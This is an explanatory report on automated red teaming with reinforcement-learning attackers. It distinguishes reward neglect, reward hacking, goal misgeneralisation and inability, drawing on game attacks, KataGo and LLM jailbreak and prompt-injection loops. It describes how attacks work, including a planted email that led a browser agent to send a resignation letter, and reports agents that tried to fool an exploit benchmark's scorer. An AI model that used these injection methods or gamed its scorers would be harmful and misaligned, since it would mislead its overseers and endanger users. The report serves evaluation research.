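# Reinforcement-learning attackers that do not pursue their reward, and what this means for automated red teaming

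## What an automated attacker is told to do and what it is rewarded for

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. In automated red teaming, an AI agent, called the attacker, does this work. The system it attacks, called the target, is often an AI system too, such as a chatbot, an assistant that browses the web, or a filter that screens messages for private data. Developers may simply instruct an existing model to attack, or they may train one by rewarding it when an attack succeeds. Either way, a program scores the attempts, and the developers treat the scores as evidence about the target, with fewer successes suggesting a stronger one.

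That inference holds only if the attacker was doing what its designers wanted. Training may barely change the attacker, or it may teach the attacker to score well without breaking the target. The attacker may also learn a habit that helps only in training, or it may try to break the target and fail. More than one of these can produce a low score, or a high score without a successful attack, and each supports a different conclusion about the target.

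### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual account. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward from its surroundings, then takes an action. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Training aims to find a policy with as high an average reward as possible, sometimes counting later rewards for less than earlier ones.

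In current systems the policy is a neural network. For a language model, the observation is the text so far, an action is the next word or part of a word, and each finished message usually earns one reward. After a batch of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward shapes the policy through this adjustment, so the network need not receive the reward as an input, and a network that does receive it may not have learned to use it.

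Trainers of language models usually add a counterweight. They keep a copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and subtract a penalty that grows as the trained policy drifts away from it. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give for training on human feedback, the quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

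where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the price of differing. With β at zero only the reward counts. With β very large the model hardly moves, whatever the reward.

Games have a built-in reward, such as a win or a score. Leike and colleagues point out that most useful tasks do not, because what the user wants exists only in the user's intentions, and someone has to build a numerical reward to stand in for that. Red teaming is mostly the same, since a chatbot does not produce a score when someone talks it into misbehaving.

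### One round of automated red teaming

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, a team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia describes a red-teaming loop in enough detail to follow a round from start to finish (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026). The loop targets guardrails in a financial-services system, which are the filters that check what users send to a language model and what the model sends back.

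In each round, a goal generator produces four goals, each with a criterion for success, and the attacker, a language model, writes twelve attacks per goal, for a total of 48. The target responds to each attack. A scorer then compares the response with the goal and returns a compliance score c between 0 and 1, where 1 means the target kept to its policy and a low score means it gave in to the attack. The attacker's reward is r = 1 − c. The type of scorer depends on the goal. A program can detect leaks of the target's hidden instructions by matching strings, while the bank uses a language model, called a judge, to decide whether a reply broke a policy. If the target returns nothing or the scorer's output makes no sense, the attempt gets c = 1 and is excluded from training, so that a crash does not count as a successful attack.

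The last step is the update, which compares each attack only with the other attacks on the same goal. Its advantage is

A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in that group of twelve. Suppose eleven attacks earn 0.1 and one earns 0.9. The mean is then about 0.17 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the good attack gets an advantage of roughly 2.3 and each of the others roughly −0.2. The training algorithm makes the text of the good attack more probable and the text of the others slightly less so, with a small penalty (β = 0.02) for leaving the reference model. If all twelve earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has nothing to teach; the bank's loop discards such groups. The updated attacker then starts the next round, and the reported runs last for fifty.

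The part of the system that changes the attacker's weights uses only the text of each attack and its advantage, and never contacts the target or the scorer. At this stage, what the bank wanted is represented only by the advantage, which is one number per attack.

Developers use the same scores to compute the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the scorer counts as successful. Liu and colleagues count an attempt as successful when c falls below 0.25, so an attacker that learns to push c from 0.9 down to 0.5 earns much more reward without raising its success rate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the rate as a standard metric. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the common definition, the proportion of attempts that breach a model's safeguards, but notes that studies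 vary in how they define and apply it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

### Attackers in games, in conversation and in software

In the oldest setting, a game, the attacker learns to play against another agent, known in the games literature as the victim, and its reward is the result of the match. The rules determine who won, so there is little room to dispute the score.

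Most current work concerns language models that write prompts. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against the larger GPT-4 Turbo on two tasks. The first was jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its safety training should prevent. The second was indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output and the target follows them instead of its user. Their results show how much a success rate depends on how it is scored. They also trained an attacker in an older style, with a general content-moderation classifier as its only measure of success. According to that classifier, 96 per cent of its jailbreaks worked, but none worked when scored on whether the target had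 done the particular thing the goal named.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker of this kind, used against the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times in this way before it commits to a final version. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harms it wanted to find take many steps, so signals of success are rare and come late. In one attack the attacker found, an email was planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the chief executive a letter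 of resignation. OpenAI then trained a new version of the browser agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. These examples are good evidence that a trained attacker can find real faults, but OpenAI gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how often it does.

Other attackers target software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium browsers, and in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent gets the vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and must turn these into an attack that runs code without permission. A secret string, the flag, is stored where only such code can reach it. To succeed, the agent must submit the flag, and a judge must then confirm from the record of the run that the agent used the flaw it was given rather than some easier way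 in.

ExploitGym tests models that have already been trained, and its score doesn't change their weights. An agent being tested can respond to the scoring only through what it has learned about it from its instructions, its environment or its earlier training. People loosely use "reward" both for a score that updates a model's weights and for one that only measures its performance, and the difference will matter later in this report.

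### From what the designers want to what the attacker does

Suppose a bank wants to test the assistant on its website. It invents a customer, gives her an account number, and puts her record where the assistant can look it up. Then it runs an automated attacker against the assistant.

The bank wants to learn how a stranger could get customers' data out of the assistant, so that it can close those routes. This is the intended objective, and it exists only in the minds of the people who ordered the test. The stated objective is the instruction in the attacker's prompt to make the assistant reveal a particular customer's account number. The computed reward is whatever the scorer returns, such as a judge's rating of each reply, between 0 and 1, for how much confidential information the assistant disclosed. The behaviour is the messages that the attacker writes after some rounds of training. Designers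 hope that all four agree, but each can differ from the one before it.

The attacker's instruction doesn't fully capture what the bank wants to test. If the attacker's prompt contains the account number, the attacker can paste the number into its own message and ask the assistant to repeat it. If the assistant does, the attacker has followed its instruction, but the bank has learned nothing. The instruction also names only one customer, while the bank cares about all of them. If an attack depends on an oddity in that customer's invented record, the bank learns little about the others.

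The attacker's instruction and its reward are specified separately, even when they come from the same idea. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write goals in pairs, with an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge. In one pair, the attacker had to get the target to say that the user had won a car, and the judge checked whether the text mentioned winning a car. A reply that refuses to say so may well mention it. In the bank example, the judge checks for confidential information in general, so the attacker earns a reward if the assistant gives out the customer's email address or quotes an internal procedure, even if the account number stays safe. This is off-target credit, which means reward for a failure other than the one assigned. Scorers also make cruder errors, such as rewarding a plain refusal. The second check in ExploitGym is meant to prevent mismatches between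 the instruction and the reward.

The reward often includes terms that nobody would put in the instruction. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the success score by three other terms: how closely the attack resembled an example, how much its style differed from earlier attempts, and how short it was. They multiplied the terms so that the attacker could not neglect one and make up for it with the others. An attacker that earns a middling reward may therefore be a poor one that varies its style or a good one that repeats itself.

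The last link is between the reward and the attacker's behaviour, and it can fail even when the scorer is flawless. Leike and colleagues call this failure the reward-result gap. To find it, one infers from the trained agent's behaviour which reward it seems to be maximising, then compares that with the reward it was given. They list causes including rewards that come too rarely or on the wrong scale, training that stalls, too little exploration of alternatives, and conditions that change after training. The list mixes cases in which the agent never learned to pursue the reward with cases in which it did but what it learned failed to carry over, and red teaming needs separate names for the two.

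### Neglect, hacking, misgeneralisation and inability

People say that an attacker "ignores" its task, its instructions or its reward when it goes wrong in almost any way. Researchers use the word just as loosely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the word to a video-game agent that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and kept doing so after the coin had moved. Beutel and colleagues apply it to an attacker that worked on only one half of its success score. Technical terms are also inconsistent. Wang, Tian and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the names that are synonymous with reward hacking or close to it, whereas other authors keep the two strictly apart. "Reward neglect" has no settled definition, so the one that follows is a working definition.

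Reward neglect is behaviour that would be much the same if the computed reward were different. The bank's attacker ends its fifty rounds writing the same polite requests it wrote at the start, and it would have done the same if the judge had rewarded something else. An attacker can neglect its reward and still succeed. A model that could already coax assistants before training may break this one repeatedly because it was prompted to, with no contribution from the reward. Those successes are real, but the bank cannot claim that training made the attacker search harder.

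Reward hacking means earning a high computed reward without achieving the intended objective, which is close to the definition in Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). Suppose the judge rewards any string of digits that looks like an account number. The attacker learns to make the assistant invent one, and its reward rises even though the assistant never reveals the customer's record. Some theorists also require that pursuing the flawed reward make performance on the true objective worse than before. By that definition, an attacker that earns reward for invented numbers but finds as many real leaks as before is not reward hacking. The wider definition suits red teaming better, because false successes make the count of leaks wrong whether or not the attacker finds fewer real ones. Leike and colleagues also distinguish gaming a badly designed reward from tampering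 with the process that computes it. Agents can attempt tampering even when they are not trained on the score, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found of the OpenAI agents that tried to fool the ExploitGym scorer.

Reward hacking is nearly the opposite of reward neglect, because an attacker that hacks its reward still pursues it. "Pursues" here means that the attacker's behaviour follows the reward, which need not imply anything about desires. Retraining with a repaired judge should therefore change the behaviour of an attacker that hacks its reward, but one that neglects its reward will behave as before.

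In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, it shared the space with a bot that visited them in the correct order, so following the bot earned reward. The researchers then substituted a bot that took a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and lost reward, even though it could observe its running reward. The scoring was correct throughout. In the bank example, suppose an attacker were trained against an early version of the assistant that gave account numbers to anyone it identified as staff. The attacker would learn to pass for staff. Against a newer version that asks for further proof, it might still expertly gain the assistant's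 trust but never go on to seek the account number.

An attacker may pursue its assigned goal and fail because the target is too strong or the attacker too weak. When Shah and colleagues turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. They classify this as a failure of capability, not pursuit of a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also distinguishes an agent that stops acting usefully from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. In ExploitGym, the best performer, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours. Its failure on the other 741 is not evidence that it wasn't trying to solve them. Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if a little tuning or better prompting would quickly get it to do it, and the bank could apply the same test to an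 attacker that keeps failing.

The four diagnoses can overlap, and inability can cause neglect. If the attacker cannot change the score with any of its twelve attacks on a goal, every advantage is zero and training leaves the attacker unchanged.

Whether an attacker neglects its reward also depends on which reward one imagines changing. The agent that followed the wrong bot is better described as a case of misgeneralisation than of neglect, because a different reward in training would have produced a different agent, even though the falling reward during the test did not change its course. For an attacker under training, then, the definition of neglect should refer to the reward used in training. For a model that developers only instruct, it should refer to the scoring that the model has been told about or can observe. If a reward has several parts, one should apply the definition to each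 part separately. The attacker that let half of its success score go pursued its total reward well enough, but it neglected the half that measured whether the target had done the particular thing assigned.

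## Game-playing attackers with a clear reward

Games are a good place to look for attackers that don't pursue their reward, because a faulty scorer can't explain their behavior. Several attackers trained only to win at first seem to ignore the game entirely.

### The blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers for four games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, which differ in the robots' bodies, a player wins by staying up after its opponent has fallen. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. Other researchers had trained the victim policies for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against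 older versions of its opponent.

Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy and gave the attacker one reward at the end of the match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, with no reward for standing, running or blocking. The attacker could not inspect the victim's network or edit its observations, so it could affect the victim only by moving its own body. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims.

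In You Shall Not Pass, the trained blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never got up. The runner fell over without the blocker touching it. The trained blocker won 86 per cent of matches, while a normal blocker won 47 per cent.

Anyone watching only the blocker would probably think training had failed. To test whether a useless opponent would do as well, the researchers tried a limp body that applied no force to its joints and another that moved at random. Each won less than 1 per cent of matches in You Shall Not Pass, so lying down is not enough to win. The attacker had found particular positions that disrupted this runner. The evidence is weaker in Kick and Defend, where the limp and random players won 30 to 50 per cent of matches.

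In a further test, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. A normal blocker then won 78 per cent of matches, up from 47 per cent, but the runner won 99 per cent against the fallen attacker. The attacker had therefore been stopping the runner only through what the runner observed.

The attacker also behaved differently where falling over would cost it the match. In Sumo Humans it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle it. Kneeling succeeded in only 62 and 45 per cent of matches against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. In Sumo Ants the attackers mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an ant has fewer joints with which to disturb its opponent's observations, which would make this a case of inability.

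Odd behaviour is therefore no evidence that an attacker is neglecting its reward if the reward is only for winning. People expect a blocker to block because that is how they would try to win, but the reward does not depend on how the attacker wins. The attacker's posture also cannot show what it would have done under a different reward. Two more informative tests are whether training raised the win rate above that of a player that does nothing, and whether the behaviour changes when the way to win changes. The attacker in You Shall Not Pass meets both. When the researchers retrained the runner against the attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. They then trained new attackers against the retrained runner, and these won at least as often as the original had, by lying where the runner would trip over them.

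Whether this counts as success depends on the designer's goal. The robot is useless as a blocker, but it did show that the runner isn't safe to rely on.

### Attackers that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs

These runners may not have been very good to begin with. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) addressed this concern by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo uses a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

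The attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They started with random weights, first playing an early, weaker version and moving on to a stronger one whenever their win rate passed a threshold. They could query KataGo's network, which let them predict its replies when searching for a move.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's computing budget. It secured one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for which KataGo had been trained and configured, territory with enemy stones in it does not count, so the attacker won, which is what it was rewarded for. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, so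 a tester who cares about ordinary play might dismiss the result.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits per move, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

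The same attacker loses to human amateurs. It was rewarded only for beating KataGo, so it could become very good at that while remaining poor at Go in general. The researchers wanted this pattern, because an attacker that won by playing better Go would not have revealed a particular weakness in KataGo.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used little search. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the hardened networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same May 2023 network, even though that network was now searching much more. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the two alternated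 nine rounds of attack and defence. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, to test whether the weakness came from the network's design. The table gives the results for newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Method of the new attack | Attacker's win rate | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2023 | Ring | 47% | 4,096 |
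| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | Victim gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

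The defences did weaken one attacker, which won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds but only 4 per cent when the victim searched 4,096 visits. The 42 per cent in the next row came from a different attacker that had trained for longer. However, stopping a known attacker is poor evidence that a defence will stop the next one. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but none of their defences withstood attackers that could keep learning.

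Their nine rounds also show that an exact reward can yield a misleading score. All the attackers had the same reward, and no game could have been scored wrongly, but those from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the victims they had trained on. A tester could easily have mistaken those victims for the hardened ones. The ninth attacker beat them, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers won less often because they had become stuck during training, and that their victims were no more robust than the last victim.

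### Exact rewards for the wrong purpose

An attacker can pursue an exact reward and still not do what a tester wants. Gleave and colleagues rewarded each attacker for its own results, assuming that the games were zero-sum, meaning that whatever the attacker gains, the victim loses. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* that most real games are not zero-sum. A draw may penalize both players equally. In the strategy video game StarCraft II, designers often add intermediate rewards for things like collecting resources, so an attacker can increase its own total while barely affecting its opponent.

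Guo and colleagues therefore trained the attacker to maximise a difference,

V(attacker) − V(victim),

where V is the total reward that a player can expect from the current state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose one plan would earn the attacker 10 and leave the victim with 8, while another would earn the attacker 7 and leave the victim with 1. An attacker paid for its own reward prefers the first plan, by 10 to 7. An attacker paid for the difference prefers the second, by 6 to 2. In a zero-sum game, V(victim) is always −V(attacker), so the difference is just twice the attacker's own value and both rewards favour the same plan. The new objective does require the attacker to know the victim's rewards as they arrive, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic in most games.

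In StarCraft II the new attacker won 98 per cent of matches, compared with 31 per cent for the older method. Both attackers played the same game against the same victim, so a tester who had run only the older one would have attributed its low win rate to a fairly strong victim. The gains were smaller in the robot games, where the players' interests were already more directly opposed.

Relying on the older attacker would also have produced a weaker defence. Guo and colleagues retrained the StarCraft victim against each kind of attacker. After training against the older attacker, the victim won or drew 87 per cent of matches against it, but only 4 per cent against the new one. After training against the new attacker, it won or drew 89 per cent of matches against that attacker and 99 per cent against the older one.

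In Sumo Ants, neither method won many matches, but the new attacker learned to throw itself out of the ring. Under the game's rules, a player that falls without having touched its opponent gets a draw, and the attacker won or drew about 88 per cent of matches. Blinding the victim made almost no difference, whereas in You Shall Not Pass it raised the share of matches that the victim won or drew from 26 to 98 per cent. Jumping out of the ring exploits the rules and would work against nearly any opponent. The attacker was pursuing its reward, since a draw leaves the difference higher than a defeat does, but those draws are not evidence of how well the victim wrestles.

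Attackers that aim to lower the victim's reward can also miss dangerous failures. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker rewarded for reducing the robot's score will steer it away from the coins. Suppose the robot earns one point per coin and its reward does not depend on the bomb. It then scores zero whether it gets stuck in a corner or drives straight into the bomb. The attacker has no reason to prefer the collision, although that is the failure a safety tester most needs to know about. Longer training would not help, because both outcomes give the attacker the same reward.

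RAT lets people choose the failure. They watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and pick the one closer to what they want to cause. A model then learns a reward for each step that fits their choices, according to

P(clip 0 preferred to clip 1) = exp(R₀) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁)),

where R₀ and R₁ are the learned rewards summed over each clip. A separate policy, the intention policy, learns to earn this reward and so provides a model of the desired misbehaviour at every step. The attacker then learns to make small changes to the victim's observations so that the victim acts as the intention policy would. It does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, with extra weight on the moments that matter most. Editing observations gives it more power than the attackers in the robot games had, since they could only move their bodies.

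Bai and colleagues report that RAT causes chosen behaviours in simulated robots more effectively than earlier attacks. It uses a reward estimated from human comparisons instead of the exact reward a game provides, and an attacker can exploit errors in that estimate. Testers who want a particular failure will usually have to give up an exact reward too, because few games have rules that define that failure.

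### When the setting or the opponent changes

All the attackers so far faced the victim they had trained against, or a version of it. What an agent learns from an exact reward may not carry over to new conditions. The best-known demonstration involves no attack. It is the video-game agent mentioned earlier, which kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained it on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

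When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully. The coin had some effect on its behaviour, since the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that couldn't see it would have.

"Run to the end" could mean several things, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the coin or the wall. The critic, a second part of the network, was trained on the same correct reward to predict how much reward lay ahead, but it learned a different wrong lesson. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference.

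Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin randomly within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent behaved correctly when it kept learning in the changed levels without any reward there. The amount of variety an agent needs depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

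They also offer a formal way to tell a wrong goal from lost skill, by comparing two probabilities for a record of behaviour τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ if an agent were pursuing some goal, averaged over a range of possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ if a mechanism with no goal were responding to what was in front of it. If the reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ), the agent has misgeneralised. On a small grid, this test gave a probability above 0.99 of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that walked efficiently to where the target used to be, and 0.07 to one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation becomes impractical in larger environments, and the possible goals of an attacker that writes text would be hard to list.

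Another of their experiments more closely resembles a multi-step attack. An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely tried to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of them. Collecting keys had been the hard part in training, and the agent kept doing it when extra keys no longer helped it earn reward.

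The best data on how well an attacker works against a new victim come from Go. Wang and colleagues tested the ring attacker, which had trained only on KataGo, against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues found that it won 2.5 per cent against their vision transformer. An attack that worked on the latest KataGo network carried over well to a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not to a much earlier one.

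The other programs were also vulnerable, and these rates are low because the attacker had not been able to exploit the weakness reliably. A Go expert among the researchers learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games and used it to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo in the same way. When Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against the vision transformer, it won 78 per cent of games, even though this victim searched far more than the one it had previously beaten 2.5 per cent of the time.

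A win rate can't show whether the attacker had misgeneralised or simply lost its skill, so someone would have to examine the games. Its search used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so many of its predictions would have been wrong against another program, which points to lost skill. Misgeneralisation would be the better description if the attacker still skilfully lured its opponents into building rings that it could not capture. In either case, a tester who sees a low score on a new target should train the attacker further before drawing conclusions about the target.

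Guo and colleagues found that attackers exploiting an unfair rule transferred to new victims more successfully than those relying on strange movements. The victims differed only in their training settings and starting conditions, so the finding may not hold more widely, but it is consistent with Sumo Ants, where jumping out of the ring barely depended on the opponent. An attack that works on every target may therefore reveal a flaw in the test those targets share.

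### Whether an attacker aims at its reward

The CoinRun agent earned nearly all the available reward in training without learning to seek the coin. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar but more general argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He distinguishes an agent that gets a lot of reward from a "reward optimizer", which reliably chooses the reward when it can either complete the task or get the reward, but not both. In his example, the task is eating pizza, and a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward.

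Turner's argument rests on how training changes a network. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its own attempts, the update after an action is proportional to

A × ∇ log π(action | observation),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action, the gradient ∇ is the change in the weights that would make the action more probable, and A is the advantage, as in the bank's training loop. The reward enters only through A, as a multiplier. It strengthens whatever computation led to the action, whether that was "go to the coin", "move right" or "maximise reward". The update contains nothing that would make the network represent reward or care about it, so one cannot infer from high reward in training that reward is what the agent is after.

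On this view, training strengthened the fallen blocker's movements because they preceded wins, and the blocker need not have any idea of winning. The agent described by Shah and colleagues, which followed a misleading bot while its observed reward fell, also supports Turner's view. So does the CoinRun agent, which continued past the place where its own critic predicted the most reward.

Critics reply that the argument covers too few systems. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan with a model of their surroundings. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with such a method, but the attackers of KataGo search through possible continuations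 at every move, using a network trained to predict who will win. It is natural to describe such a program as aiming to win while it plays.

It still aims at a prediction, though, and predictions can also misgeneralise. If the CoinRun agent had used its critic to plan its route, it would presumably have headed for the wall, because the critic's values were highest there. Planning makes an agent pursue its target more consistently, but that target is the designers' reward only if the agent has learned to predict that reward correctly.

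A more serious reply is that a capable language model has read a great deal about rewards, graders and tests before anyone trains it to attack, so it may work out that something is scoring it and ask what would score well. On Turner's account of the update, training will strengthen this reasoning if it leads to higher rewards, just as it strengthened the blocker's fall. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool the ExploitGym scorer did so with no reward updating them. Turner's argument is therefore a sound warning against inferring an agent's aims from its reward, but it gives little assurance that a capable attacker won't aim for the score.

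Games cannot show which description fits a given attacker. Turner's definition would require giving it a choice between credit without a real success and a real success without credit. You Shall Not Pass never offers that choice, because winning the match earns the reward. Credit and success do separate when a fallible judge scores the attempts, but even then an attacker with a habit that earns reward may behave exactly like one that is trying to score well. If the judge changes and the attacker can tell, the one with a habit will carry on as before until further training alters it, while the one that aims at the score should adapt at once.

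## Rewards too weak to change the attacker

An attacker can learn a habit or an aim from its reward only if the reward changes the attacker's behavior. Sometimes the reward barely changes it, which is reward neglect in the strict sense. This can happen when the penalty for diverging from the reference model outweighs the reward, or when the attacker never produces a successful attack for training to reinforce. Earlier training may also make the attacker refuse to write the attacks that would earn the reward.

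### How far a reward can move the attacker

The usual training objective, expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution. The best possible policy, π*, gives each attack a the probability

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β),

where π_ref(a) is the attack's probability under the reference model and r(a) is its reward. The sign ∝ means that one still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

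*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Write the objective as a sum over attacks, add a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and set the derivative for each attack to zero. The result is

r(a) − β · (log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives the formula, because the rescaling cancels the terms that are the same for every attack. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had results of this form by 2007, and researchers who train language models later rediscovered most of them.

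Two consequences matter for red teaming. Training only reweights what the reference model could already write, so an attack that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. Training also shifts probability between attacks only according to how much their rewards differ, relative to β. If every attack gets the same reward, the best policy is the reference model.

Suppose that one type of attack makes up 1 per cent of what the reference model writes and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of that attack by e², or about 7.4, and its share rises to only about 7 per cent. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share rises above 99 per cent. An attack that starts out a hundred times rarer needs a much smaller β:

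| β | Final share of an attack that starts at 1% | Final share of an attack that starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 69% |

At β = 0.5, even a perfectly trained attacker would barely pursue its reward. Developers usually choose smaller values. The Commonwealth Bank's loop uses 0.02, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001 for an attacker built at NVIDIA. Penalties that small would barely restrain an attacker that could gain a full point of reward, but they can still matter when the judge scores attacks almost equally. If the better attack earns only 0.05 more than the rest, its share of attacks rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent at β = 0.02. These figures are rough because the bank's loop uses standardised advantages, which enlarge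 small differences, rather than raw rewards.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when every output either succeeds or fails, setting β too close to zero pushes a real network towards repeating a few successful outputs, because the network cannot represent the ideal mixture of all successful outputs.

The formula describes where training would end if the attacker had tried every possible attack. A real attacker learns only from the attacks it writes, so it can fail to pursue its reward even when β is tiny.

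### Groups without a single success

The bank's loop uses a form of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a family of methods that compare attempts within a group. In all of these methods, the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails.

How often it happens depends on the attacker's success rate p and the group size G. With rewards of only 0 or 1, the probability that a whole group earns the same reward is

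(1 − p)^G + p^G,

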